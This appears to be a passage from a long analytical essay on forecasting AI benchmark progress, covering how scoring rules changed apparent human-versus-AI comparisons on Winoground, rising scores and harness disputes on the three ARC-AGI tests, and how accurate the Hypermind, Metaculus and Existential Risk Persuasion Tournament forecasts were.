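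| November 2023 | GPT-4V, told to describe first | 75.3 | 68.8 | 58.8 | Chooses between two options |
| April 2024 | CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 | Probability of answering "yes" |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.8 | Probability of answering "yes" |
| 2022 | Crowdworkers | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | Share who said "yes" |

Nobody appears to have published a higher group score under the original rule since GPT-4.1's 69.75%. An example counts toward the group score only if it passes both the text and image tests, so GPT-4.1's text and image scores must each be at least that high. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4V's text score to 80% by having it describe the photograph in one turn and choose a caption in the next.

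Differences in method account for a lot of the variation in the table. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gained 19.5 points on the group score when Wu and colleagues told it to describe the relevant parts of the image before answering. CLIP-FlanT5, asked the same question each time, had a group score of 46.0% when researchers used its probability of answering "yes" and 15.3% when they used only the answer itself. Plain answers produce many ties, and the model then passes only if it says yes to both correct pairs and no to both wrong ones. VQ2's score also depends on the models it uses. It scored 30.5%, but *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports 10.0% for a version built on publicly available models.

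Even the chance level depends on the method. GPT-4V chose between two captions or two photographs, so random guesses on all four choices would pass 1/16 of the examples, or 6.25%. Wu and colleagues mistakenly list chance as 16.67%, which is the level for models that rate caption-image pairs. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) makes the reverse mistake, giving about 6.3% for such models.

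Some papers also use the same names for different scores. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) defines the group score as the average of the text and image scores, which would turn GPT-4V's 58.75% into 72%. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps the names of the text and image scores. Forecasters therefore have to check how a score is defined before copying it from a later paper.

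Progress also depended on the type of model. Some models, such as CLIP, separately convert the photograph and the caption into lists of numbers, then compare them. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.25% for SigLIP 2-Giant, one of the larger recent models of this type. That is lower than VinVL's score in 2022. In September 2025, *Long Story Short* (2025) described compositional reasoning in this kind of model as "still far from solved". A month later, Zhu and colleagues announced that AI had passed people.

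### The group matching score

Zhu and colleagues argue that the original rule counts some correct matchings as wrong. Suppose a model gives these ratings to the lightbulb example:

| | Photograph of plants around a lightbulb | Photograph of a lightbulb around plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.50 | 0.55 |

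The correct pairs have ratings of 0.80 and 0.55. The model passes the image test because each caption gets a higher rating with its own photograph. But the second photograph gets 0.60 with the wrong caption and 0.55 with the right one, so the model fails the text test and therefore the group test.

If each caption belongs to exactly one photograph, there are only two ways to match them. The correct way has a total rating of $0.80 + 0.55 = 1.35$, and the wrong way has $0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10$. Zhu and colleagues' group matching score, which they call GroupMatch, counts an example as right if

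$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21},$$

so the model passes. With random ratings, either total is equally likely to be larger, and chance rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

The new rule also cancels out a model's tendency to rate one photograph higher whatever the caption. If a model adds 0.2 to its rating of the first photograph with both captions, both totals rise by 0.2 and the result doesn't change. Under the original rule, the same tendency could make the model fail.

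Under GroupMatch, a small CLIP model's score rose from 7.25% to 60%, SigLIP-B16's from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91.38%. For the two smaller models, much of the rise comes from the higher chance level, since guessing scores 50% under GroupMatch.

### Converting the score back

Zhu and colleagues also have a way to raise the original group score, which addresses a forecaster who might object that a question about that score can't resolve on a different one. In what they call an overfitting step, they first let the model choose the better overall matching for each test example, then train it on its own choices until the chosen pairs get higher ratings than the others. If the choice was correct, the example now passes the original group test.

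The step doesn't use the answer key, but it doesn't show that the model is any better at matching captions with photographs. A few lines of code could do the same by giving the chosen pairs a rating of 1 and the others a rating of 0. Even a model that guesses at random would rise from 16.67% to 50% on the original score.

The 91.38% is a GroupMatch score. Zhu and colleagues report all their improved results this way because, they argue, the overfitting step can always convert them. They also developed a longer procedure that trains a model first on its most confident choices and then on the rest. This raised SigLIP-B16 from 67% to 72.5%, so repeated training can correct some wrong choices. GPT-4.1's result didn't use this procedure.

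Zhu and colleagues changed how they described the original rule as they revised *Test-Time Matching*. In a draft they submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, they wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with using the group score, and called the gap between the two rules an "arbitrage opportunity". In the published version (Zhu et al., 2026), they write instead that the original rule "imposes unnecessary constraints". Not all other researchers have switched rules, and *BEiTScore* (2026) still used the three original scores in May 2026.

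### Whether GPT-4.1 passed people

Zhu and colleagues have a good case that GroupMatch is closer to the task. Thrush and colleagues themselves described Winoground as matching two images with two captions, and anyone who saw all four at once would use each caption once. Rating the pairs separately also tests whether a model uses its rating scale consistently across photographs, which has little to do with understanding word order. The 91.38% score is also far above the 50% that guessing would produce.

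But the human baseline of 85.5% was scored under the original rule. The crowdworkers judged single pairs without knowing that each caption belonged to one of two photographs, and nobody converted their ratings into a best overall matching. A fair comparison would score people with GroupMatch too.

The published human scores are enough to calculate a minimum. If an example passes the text test, then $s_{11} > s_{12}$ and $s_{22} > s_{21}$, and adding these gives $s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$. The example therefore passes GroupMatch, and the same argument works for the image test. The share of examples on which people passed at least one of the two tests is

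$$89.5 + 88.5 - 85.5 = 92.5\%.$$

People therefore score at least 92.5% under GroupMatch, slightly higher than GPT-4.1. Their true score must be higher, because they fail both original tests on the magnifying-glass example but pass the new one. The workers gave one caption the same rating with both photographs and preferred the right photograph for the other caption, so the correct matching has the higher total.

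The difference between 92.5% and 91.38% is only four or five examples out of 400, which could easily be chance. Adjusting for guessing also puts the two about level. If we subtract the chance score and divide by the distance from chance to 100%, GPT-4.1 gets

$$\frac{91.38 - 50}{50} \approx 83\%,$$

and the crowdworkers' original group score gives

$$\frac{85.5 - 16.67}{83.33} \approx 83\%.$$

This adjustment is rough because it assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses at random, but it shows how misleading it is to compare scores across the two rules. Zhu and colleagues present SigLIP-B16's 67% as better than every earlier result, including GPT-4V's 58.75%. After the adjustment, SigLIP-B16 gets 34%, while GPT-4V, whose two-option questions have a 6.25% chance level, gets 56%.

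A similar mismatch could have produced a near-superhuman result two years earlier. In November 2023, GPT-4V passed at least one of the text and image tests on $75.25 + 68.75 - 58.75 = 85.25\%$ of the examples, one example short of the human group score. People would get 92.5% by the same measure, so comparing GPT-4V's 85.25% with the human group score would have been just as unfair.

GPT-4.1 was therefore roughly level with the crowdworkers under the new rule and about 16 points behind them under the old one, so neither comparison supports the claim that it passed people. People might do better than the crowdworkers did if they saw all four items together, as Thrush and colleagues expect, so a new human baseline would be more useful than another adjustment to the old one.

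### The date for scoring a forecast

The scoring rule gives three possible answers to the question of when AI passed people on Winoground.

| Rule for the model | Rule for people | Human score | GPT-4.1's score | Date of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original group score | Original group score | 85.5% | 69.75% | No published pass |
| GroupMatch | Original group score | 85.5% | 91.38% | October 2025 |
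| GroupMatch | GroupMatch | At least 92.5% | 91.38% | No published pass |

A forecast made in 2022 or 2023 should be scored by the rule in the first row, which applied at the time. If someone gave a 70% chance that a model would beat the human group score by the end of 2025, their Brier score is 0.49 under that rule, but would be 0.09 if the judge accepted the October 2025 claim. The judge would have a reason to accept a converted score if the question had explicitly allowed models to train on the test examples without the answers. Otherwise, accepting it would change the question after the forecast was made.

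Extrapolation would have predicted too early a date under any of these rules. A straight line through the best group scores of April 2022 and November 2023 reaches 85.5% in late 2024, and so does a line on the logit scale. Almost a year later, the record under the original rule was only 69.75%.

The lack of a published pass is weak evidence about what the newest models can do. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because it was the latest GPT model that provided the probabilities they needed, which GPT-5 didn't at the time. The version they tested dates from April 2025, six months before their paper. Much stronger models have come out since, and one of them might beat 85.5% under the original rule if someone ran the test. To predict when AI can do this, rather than when someone publishes the result, a forecaster would need a question that commits a named evaluator to testing new models.

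## The ARC-AGI puzzles: predictions and scores

Unlike Winoground, ARC-AGI has an organization that keeps testing new models and publishing their scores. This makes forecasts about it easier to check, though people still argue about which humans and which test settings should count. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems its training didn't prepare it for. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests and offers prizes. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026.

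### How the three versions differ

In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid contains several gray shapes, and in each second grid the tallest shape has turned red. The solver must then redraw a new grid of gray shapes with the tallest one in red.

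ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules. For example, shapes with one hole might turn red and shapes with two holes blue, except that any shape touching the edge stays gray. Each rule is easy alone, but a solver who notices only the rule about holes gets the puzzle wrong. People make this mistake too. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a reader with an Oxford doctorate reported failing to solve one puzzle in a few minutes. A writer who had said that even a child could do them then tried the same puzzle and missed one of its rules.

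ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the goal and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first two versions of ARC-AGI count correct answers, while the third compares how many actions an AI and a person need, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

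If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI finishes it in $a$ actions, the AI's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. One that finishes every level but always takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores about 11%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the AI failed most levels. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns nothing extra, and later levels count more.

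### ARC-AGI-1: forecasts before o3

In June 2024, ARC Prize said that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-1 was 34% and that humans "easily score 85%", according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024). Forecasters on other platforms used 85% as their threshold.

| Date of forecast | Platform | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About October 2024 | Metaculus | Median date of June 2027 |
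| Final forecast | Metaculus | Median date of July 2026, with a 50% interval from June 2025 to March 2028 |
| 16 December 2024 | Manifold | 49% chance of 85% on the private puzzles by the end of 2025 |

The final Metaculus forecast comes from *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (Metaculus, 2024). The October median for the same question appears in a list beside an older question, Anthony's *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*. Metaculus resolved the question on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The result came 30 months before the October median, more than 18 months before the final one, and six months before the 50% interval began. But only four people had made forecasts, so this is weak evidence about what informed people expected.

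Metaculus had a second question with nearly the same title, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), but o3's result did not settle this one, and it was still open in November 2025. In February 2025, two months after that result, the question's six forecasters gave a median date of February 2026. By November, it had 19 forecasters and the estimate was June 2026.

One reason to withhold a "yes", which a trader on Manifold pointed out, was that o3's run above 85% had cost far more than the prize rules allowed. Another was that the o3 released to the public in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting.

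The 49% forecast came from Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, which required a score of 85% on the private puzzles. Because o3's result was on another set, it didn't decide the question. The best entry in the 2024 contest scored 53.5%, according to ARC Prize. By late October 2025, traders gave a 12% chance that anyone would claim the prize for the original puzzles that year. The Metaculus forecasters expected the first 85% score later than it came, but the Manifold traders may have been too optimistic about the cheaper systems that could win the prize.

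### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 92.5%

In May 2025 the best widely available models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the average human tester scored 60%.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Manifold: 82% chance that AI would stay below 30% for three months after a new test's launch | About 3% in May |
| 2025 | EA Forum writer: no surprise if the top score was below 60% on 1 January 2026 | 54% |
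| 13 September 2025 | Manifold: 16% chance of at least 50% by the end of the year | 54% |
| 29 October 2025 | Manifold: 6% chance of the same | 54% |

The 82% comes from Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*. In the comments, one trader tentatively expected AI to reach 50% by the end of the year, and another offered to bet against it at around even odds. Traders later put the chance much lower, and lowered it again in the autumn as time ran out. Five weeks after they put it at 6%, the record score was 54%. If the market counted that result, the September forecast has a Brier score of 0.71 and the October one 0.88.

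The company Poetiq got the 54% by putting Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement loop, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as a program that repeatedly improves its answer to a puzzle using feedback. This system cost about $30 per puzzle. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified without such a loop, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. In the 2025 contest, which limited computing costs, the best entry scored 24%, according to ARC Prize.

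The EA Forum writer's forecast was correct by six points, but it would have been wrong with a deadline two months later, because the top score had reached 84.6% by February 2026. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July. The phrase "I wouldn't be surprised" is too vague to score, as is "plausible" in the prediction about Humanity's Last Exam.

Another post on the forum, from spring 2025, cited o3's 3% score to argue that AI would be only "somewhat" better in two years. A commenter suggested that models might suddenly learn to solve such puzzles within a generation or two and jump to very high scores. That was much closer to what happened on ARC-AGI-2, although the commenter gave no probability or date either.

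### ARC-AGI-3: under 1% to 62.7% in five months

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its makers expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI. They thought that even an AI that finished a game might have to explore much more than a person. The early scores were low, which is consistent with this expectation.

| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
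| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

All five scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, but its prompt changed partway through. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a version that explicitly invites models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so part of the early rise in scores may come from the new prompt.

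In July, the newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend line were extended. The result depends on the scale used. A straight line through the scores of 0.50% in March and 7.8% in July reaches about 20% on 31 December, while a straight line through the same scores on the logit scale reaches about 90%.

Even the logit line initially gave only 27% for 3 September, less than half of Astra's actual score of 62.7%. Redrawing the line from the launch score through Opus 5's 30.2% would have given 66%, close to the actual result. But adding that one model's score two weeks later more than doubled the forecast, so the close match is weak evidence that the method works.

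The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize, however, attributed Opus 5's jump to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Marcus would predict this sort of failure, though it comes from a single game.

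ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November, followed by GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't state the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches Astra's result on OpenAI's preferred settings, so these scores may not be comparable with those in the table above. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were still complaining of failures when GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

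Forecasters couldn't safely have predicted ARC-AGI-3 scores from scores on the older ARC-AGI-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is listed at 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, is listed at 81.7% and 2.6%. Different harnesses might explain some of the gap between the two models on ARC-AGI-3.

### The average tester and the panel

AI passed the average human tester's score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, but its best score by late November 2026, 95.8%, was still below the 100% that ARC Prize lists for a "human panel". The panel gets 100% because each puzzle was solved by at least two testers within two attempts. Good Judgment Open's question on the 2025 contest (2025) quotes ARC Prize as saying that humans "collectively" scored 100%, whereas the 2024 version said that people easily score 85%.

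A panel can look far better than its members. Suppose ten people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.4^{10} - 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^9 \approx 99.8\%.$$

Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so some would be too hard for most of the ten, but test makers can leave those out. ARC Prize considered an ARC-AGI-3 game for its test sets only if at least two of ten testers had finished it. The 100% human score therefore partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. One EA Forum reader suggested that anyone who pools human results should also pool AI results, which seems fair.

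The 60% figure also has problems. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, on top of a fee of at least $115. They typically needed a little over two minutes per solved puzzle, so skipping a hard one could earn them more than persisting. With more time and a reason to persist, the same people might have scored well above 60%. The figure is still the better baseline for a forecast about "the average person", because it describes what individuals did.

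Estimates of human performance are even further apart for ARC-AGI-3. Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%. The scoring formula makes the lower figure plausible. A person who finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and fast players can't make up for this in the average because scores are capped at 100%. However, OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, since its own model had just scored 38.3%.

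ARC Prize also appears to have changed the baseline. At launch, according to The Decoder, the baseline was the second-best performance among ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize described it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level. The median is easier to match and would raise every AI's score. This change may explain why Opus 4.6's launch score of 0.25% in March was revised to 0.50% in April.

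### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for the same model. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and used OpenAI's method for condensing long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
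| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

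OpenAI had started the dispute in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness used then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

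ARC Prize had reason to use a plain harness. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the high score evidently came from the people who built the harness. But OpenAI's two settings contained no knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that are available to all of a developer's customers and weren't made for the test, if the developer reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

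The adapter is better for comparing AI with people, because human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to start again from notes. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, because it gives every model the same interface. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, mistakenly mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Under the same setup, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

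The choice matters less for the makers' forecast about efficiency, which clearly failed in the adapter. At maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. But ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, if the unpublished set still had the 55 games it had in June.

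### Whether forecasters erred in one direction

Forecasts of whether any AI system would reach a threshold mostly underestimated the speed of progress. The Metaculus medians for ARC-AGI-1 were 18 and 30 months too late, Manifold traders gave a 6% chance to a score on ARC-AGI-2 that AI reached within weeks, and the makers of ARC-AGI-3 overestimated how long people would stay more efficient than AI. Nobody in this record predicted a high score by a date when AI still scored near the minimum.

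The correct forecasts were about short periods or cheap systems. Traders were right that ARC-AGI-2 would stay hard for three months, and the EA Forum writer was right about 1 January. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored far below the 85% needed for the main prize, so anyone who had concluded from o3 that progress always beats expectations would have predicted too high a score.

This is a small sample. Two of the Metaculus forecasts came from only four and six people respectively, and many of the surprises trace back to a single development, the arrival and improvement of models that reason before answering. The record supports giving more probability to sudden jumps in the top score, but not moving every forecast earlier by a fixed number of months.

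### Tests that are easy for people and hard for AI

The makers have produced such a test twice since o3, so the traders who gave them an 82% chance in April 2025 were right to be confident. But each test has lasted less time than the one before. AI took about 11 months to outscore the average tester on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3 if OpenAI's 48% is right. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, but for most of that time the models were weak and there was little prize money, so the apparent acceleration is partly due to the starting date.

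As with Humanity's Last Exam, the makers can also get low scores at launch by choosing tasks that current models fail, and ARC-AGI-3's squared penalty reduces low scores further. So a new test may start near zero even if AI will soon gain the abilities it measures.

A fourth test of this kind still seems possible. Opus 5 struggled with Ning's unusual combination of rules, and image generators fail at requests a child could understand. But ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Most people can't do either, so a test of these abilities couldn't use the comparison with ordinary people that made the first three tests easy to interpret.

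## Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

Some of the ARC-AGI forecasts came from fewer than ten people. Three larger projects offered prizes for predicting AI progress: a 2021 contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, had commissioned in 2019. In all three, forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark scores. But in the Metaculus tournament they overestimated several other measures of AI progress, so they may not have underestimated AI progress in general.

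### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group recruited forecasters through Hypermind to predict the best published scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which Steinhardt had helped create, and MMLU. The other two tested vision, one by having systems recognize what happens in short videos and the other by having them classify small images altered to fool them. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, or about $20 per forecaster for each question.

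| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted".

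Google happened to publish Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasting question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. But an earlier deadline would only have postponed the error, because the forecasters expected just 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and Minerva had almost reached the 2025 figure three years early.

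In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that anyone predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure that his own range would have reached 50%. Someone had told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because its problems were far beyond what models could do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's project as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated" progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The 2021 evidence about experts is thin, because the contest recruited professional forecasters and Steinhardt had no advance predictions from other AI researchers. He relied on his own expectations and his impression that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

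### The second year

Steinhardt then encouraged other AI researchers to join him in publishing forecasts for June 2023. He thought he should perhaps raise his estimates because his earlier ones had been too low. The table compares his median forecasts from July 2022 with those of Metaculus and Hypermind at the time, and with a forecast of no change.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU | Total error in points |
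| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change from June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% | 38.2 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% | 19.4 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% | 7.8 |
| Metaculus | 74% | 83% | 7.8 |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% | – |

The MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, which means he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes spread evenly across the percentiles. Two outcomes near the middle are therefore a good sign but only weak evidence of calibration, since a forecaster whose ranges were far too wide would also get them.

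Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August to forecast, a month longer than Steinhardt, but the MMLU result was still far outside their range. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* had already called their MMLU median too low. The forecasters' range for MATH included the result.

Metaculus users later became too optimistic about MATH. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3%, probably from shortly before that part of the question closed. The 50% interval ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result fell just below it. A year after the big surprise, the best forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on the other test.

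### The questions for 2024 and 2025

Metaculus ran its own versions of the MATH and MMLU questions, which it intended to resolve the same way as Hypermind's. Both closed on 29 June 2025. According to Metaculus, the MATH question was still unresolved in October 2025, and the MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), was still unresolved in November.

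In a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the highest score before 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. If that result counts under Steinhardt's rules, the answer for June 2025 must be at least 94.8%. Metaculus had given a median of 88% in July 2022, and Hypermind had given 52% in 2021.

This was also a superhuman score, though the human baseline was very small. Steinhardt had reported that a Berkeley PhD student solved about 75% of the problems and an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist about 90%. In 2021 he thought the forecasters' trend would take AI to 80% by about 2028.

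The last community forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, which was almost exactly right. But the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had already scored about 95% in September 2024, so forecasters needed little foresight by the end. For the same reason, Metaculus users' median forecast of 97.2% for June 2025 is weak evidence of their ability to predict if it dates from the final weeks.

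The answer for June 2024 is less clear because of a dispute over whether scores achieved with tools count. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. If that score counts, it had already passed the 83% that Metaculus forecast for June 2024. Someone who had helped collect MATH's human scores objected that the people tested had worked without calculators, and that a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. A comment in early 2022 had ruled out calculators for Barnett's question, but Steinhardt's rules didn't mention them.

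Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excludes models whose developers trained them specifically on MMLU data, which outsiders often can't check. The 2022 median forecast for June 2025 was 93%, but without an official result, we can't say whether it was too high or too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October.

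In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had known outcomes. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
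| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures in the first three rows probably give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. FRI's article doesn't define the range, but the figures must refer to one, because the chance of any exact score is close to zero. If so, the experts' 25% puts the MMLU result at the 75th percentile of their forecast. A calibrated group would see a result that high on one question in four.

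Even the superforecasters' 7.2% puts the result at about the 93rd percentile of their forecast, so it would still have fallen within their 90% interval, which runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 missed by much more, with the results on both MATH and MMLU falling outside their 90% intervals.

The better evidence of bias is that all four outcomes were on the same side. A calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many such questions. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance that all of a calibrated group's figures would be at or below 20.1%, the superforecasters' highest, would be

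$$0.201^4 \approx 0.0016,$$

or about one in 600. For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, it would be about one in 28. But the outcomes weren't independent, so the real odds are much less extreme.

The Olympiad result also makes the averages look worse than they should. The question asked in which year AI would first win gold, so if AI hadn't won by 2025, the question would still be open and wouldn't have been among the 38. Without it, the averages are 30.0% for the experts and 12.2% for the superforecasters, which still suggests that both groups expected too little progress.

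### Olympiad gold

The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025, for a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, for a score of 0.95. Both scores are poor, and squaring the error makes them look similar even though the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

Some people who had long thought about the question gave similar odds. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed publicly about how suddenly AI would improve. A copy of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes odds of under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky. Their terms were stricter in that developers had to build the AI before the contest.

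After Minerva, Metaculus users shortened their Olympiad forecast from ten years away to seven, according to a commenter on Steinhardt's first-year results. AI systems reached the milestone in about three years.

By the summer of 2025, the gold medal was much less surprising. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that in May Google had announced a system that could solve a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. The superforecasters' 2.3% was a bad forecast, but they made it almost three years ahead. People following the latest results in early 2025 had good reason to give a much higher figure.

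### Whether experts understood AI better

The experts gave all four AI outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. They may have known something useful about the technology, but the tournament's climate questions suggest that experts may tend to expect faster progress. The experts also expected faster progress on those questions, and their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'.

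| Measure in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

People who work on a technology may simply be more optimistic about it. That optimism helped the AI experts' forecasts in 2022, but it would hurt them if progress slowed. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the experts answering in their own fields.

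FRI also found that individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The medians of many forecasts were considerably more accurate, but they didn't beat the trend rule either. FRI explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would have worked poorly for AI benchmarks, as the first row of the 2023 table shows.

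Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risks. Being right about the MATH benchmark was therefore not a reason to trust a participant more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

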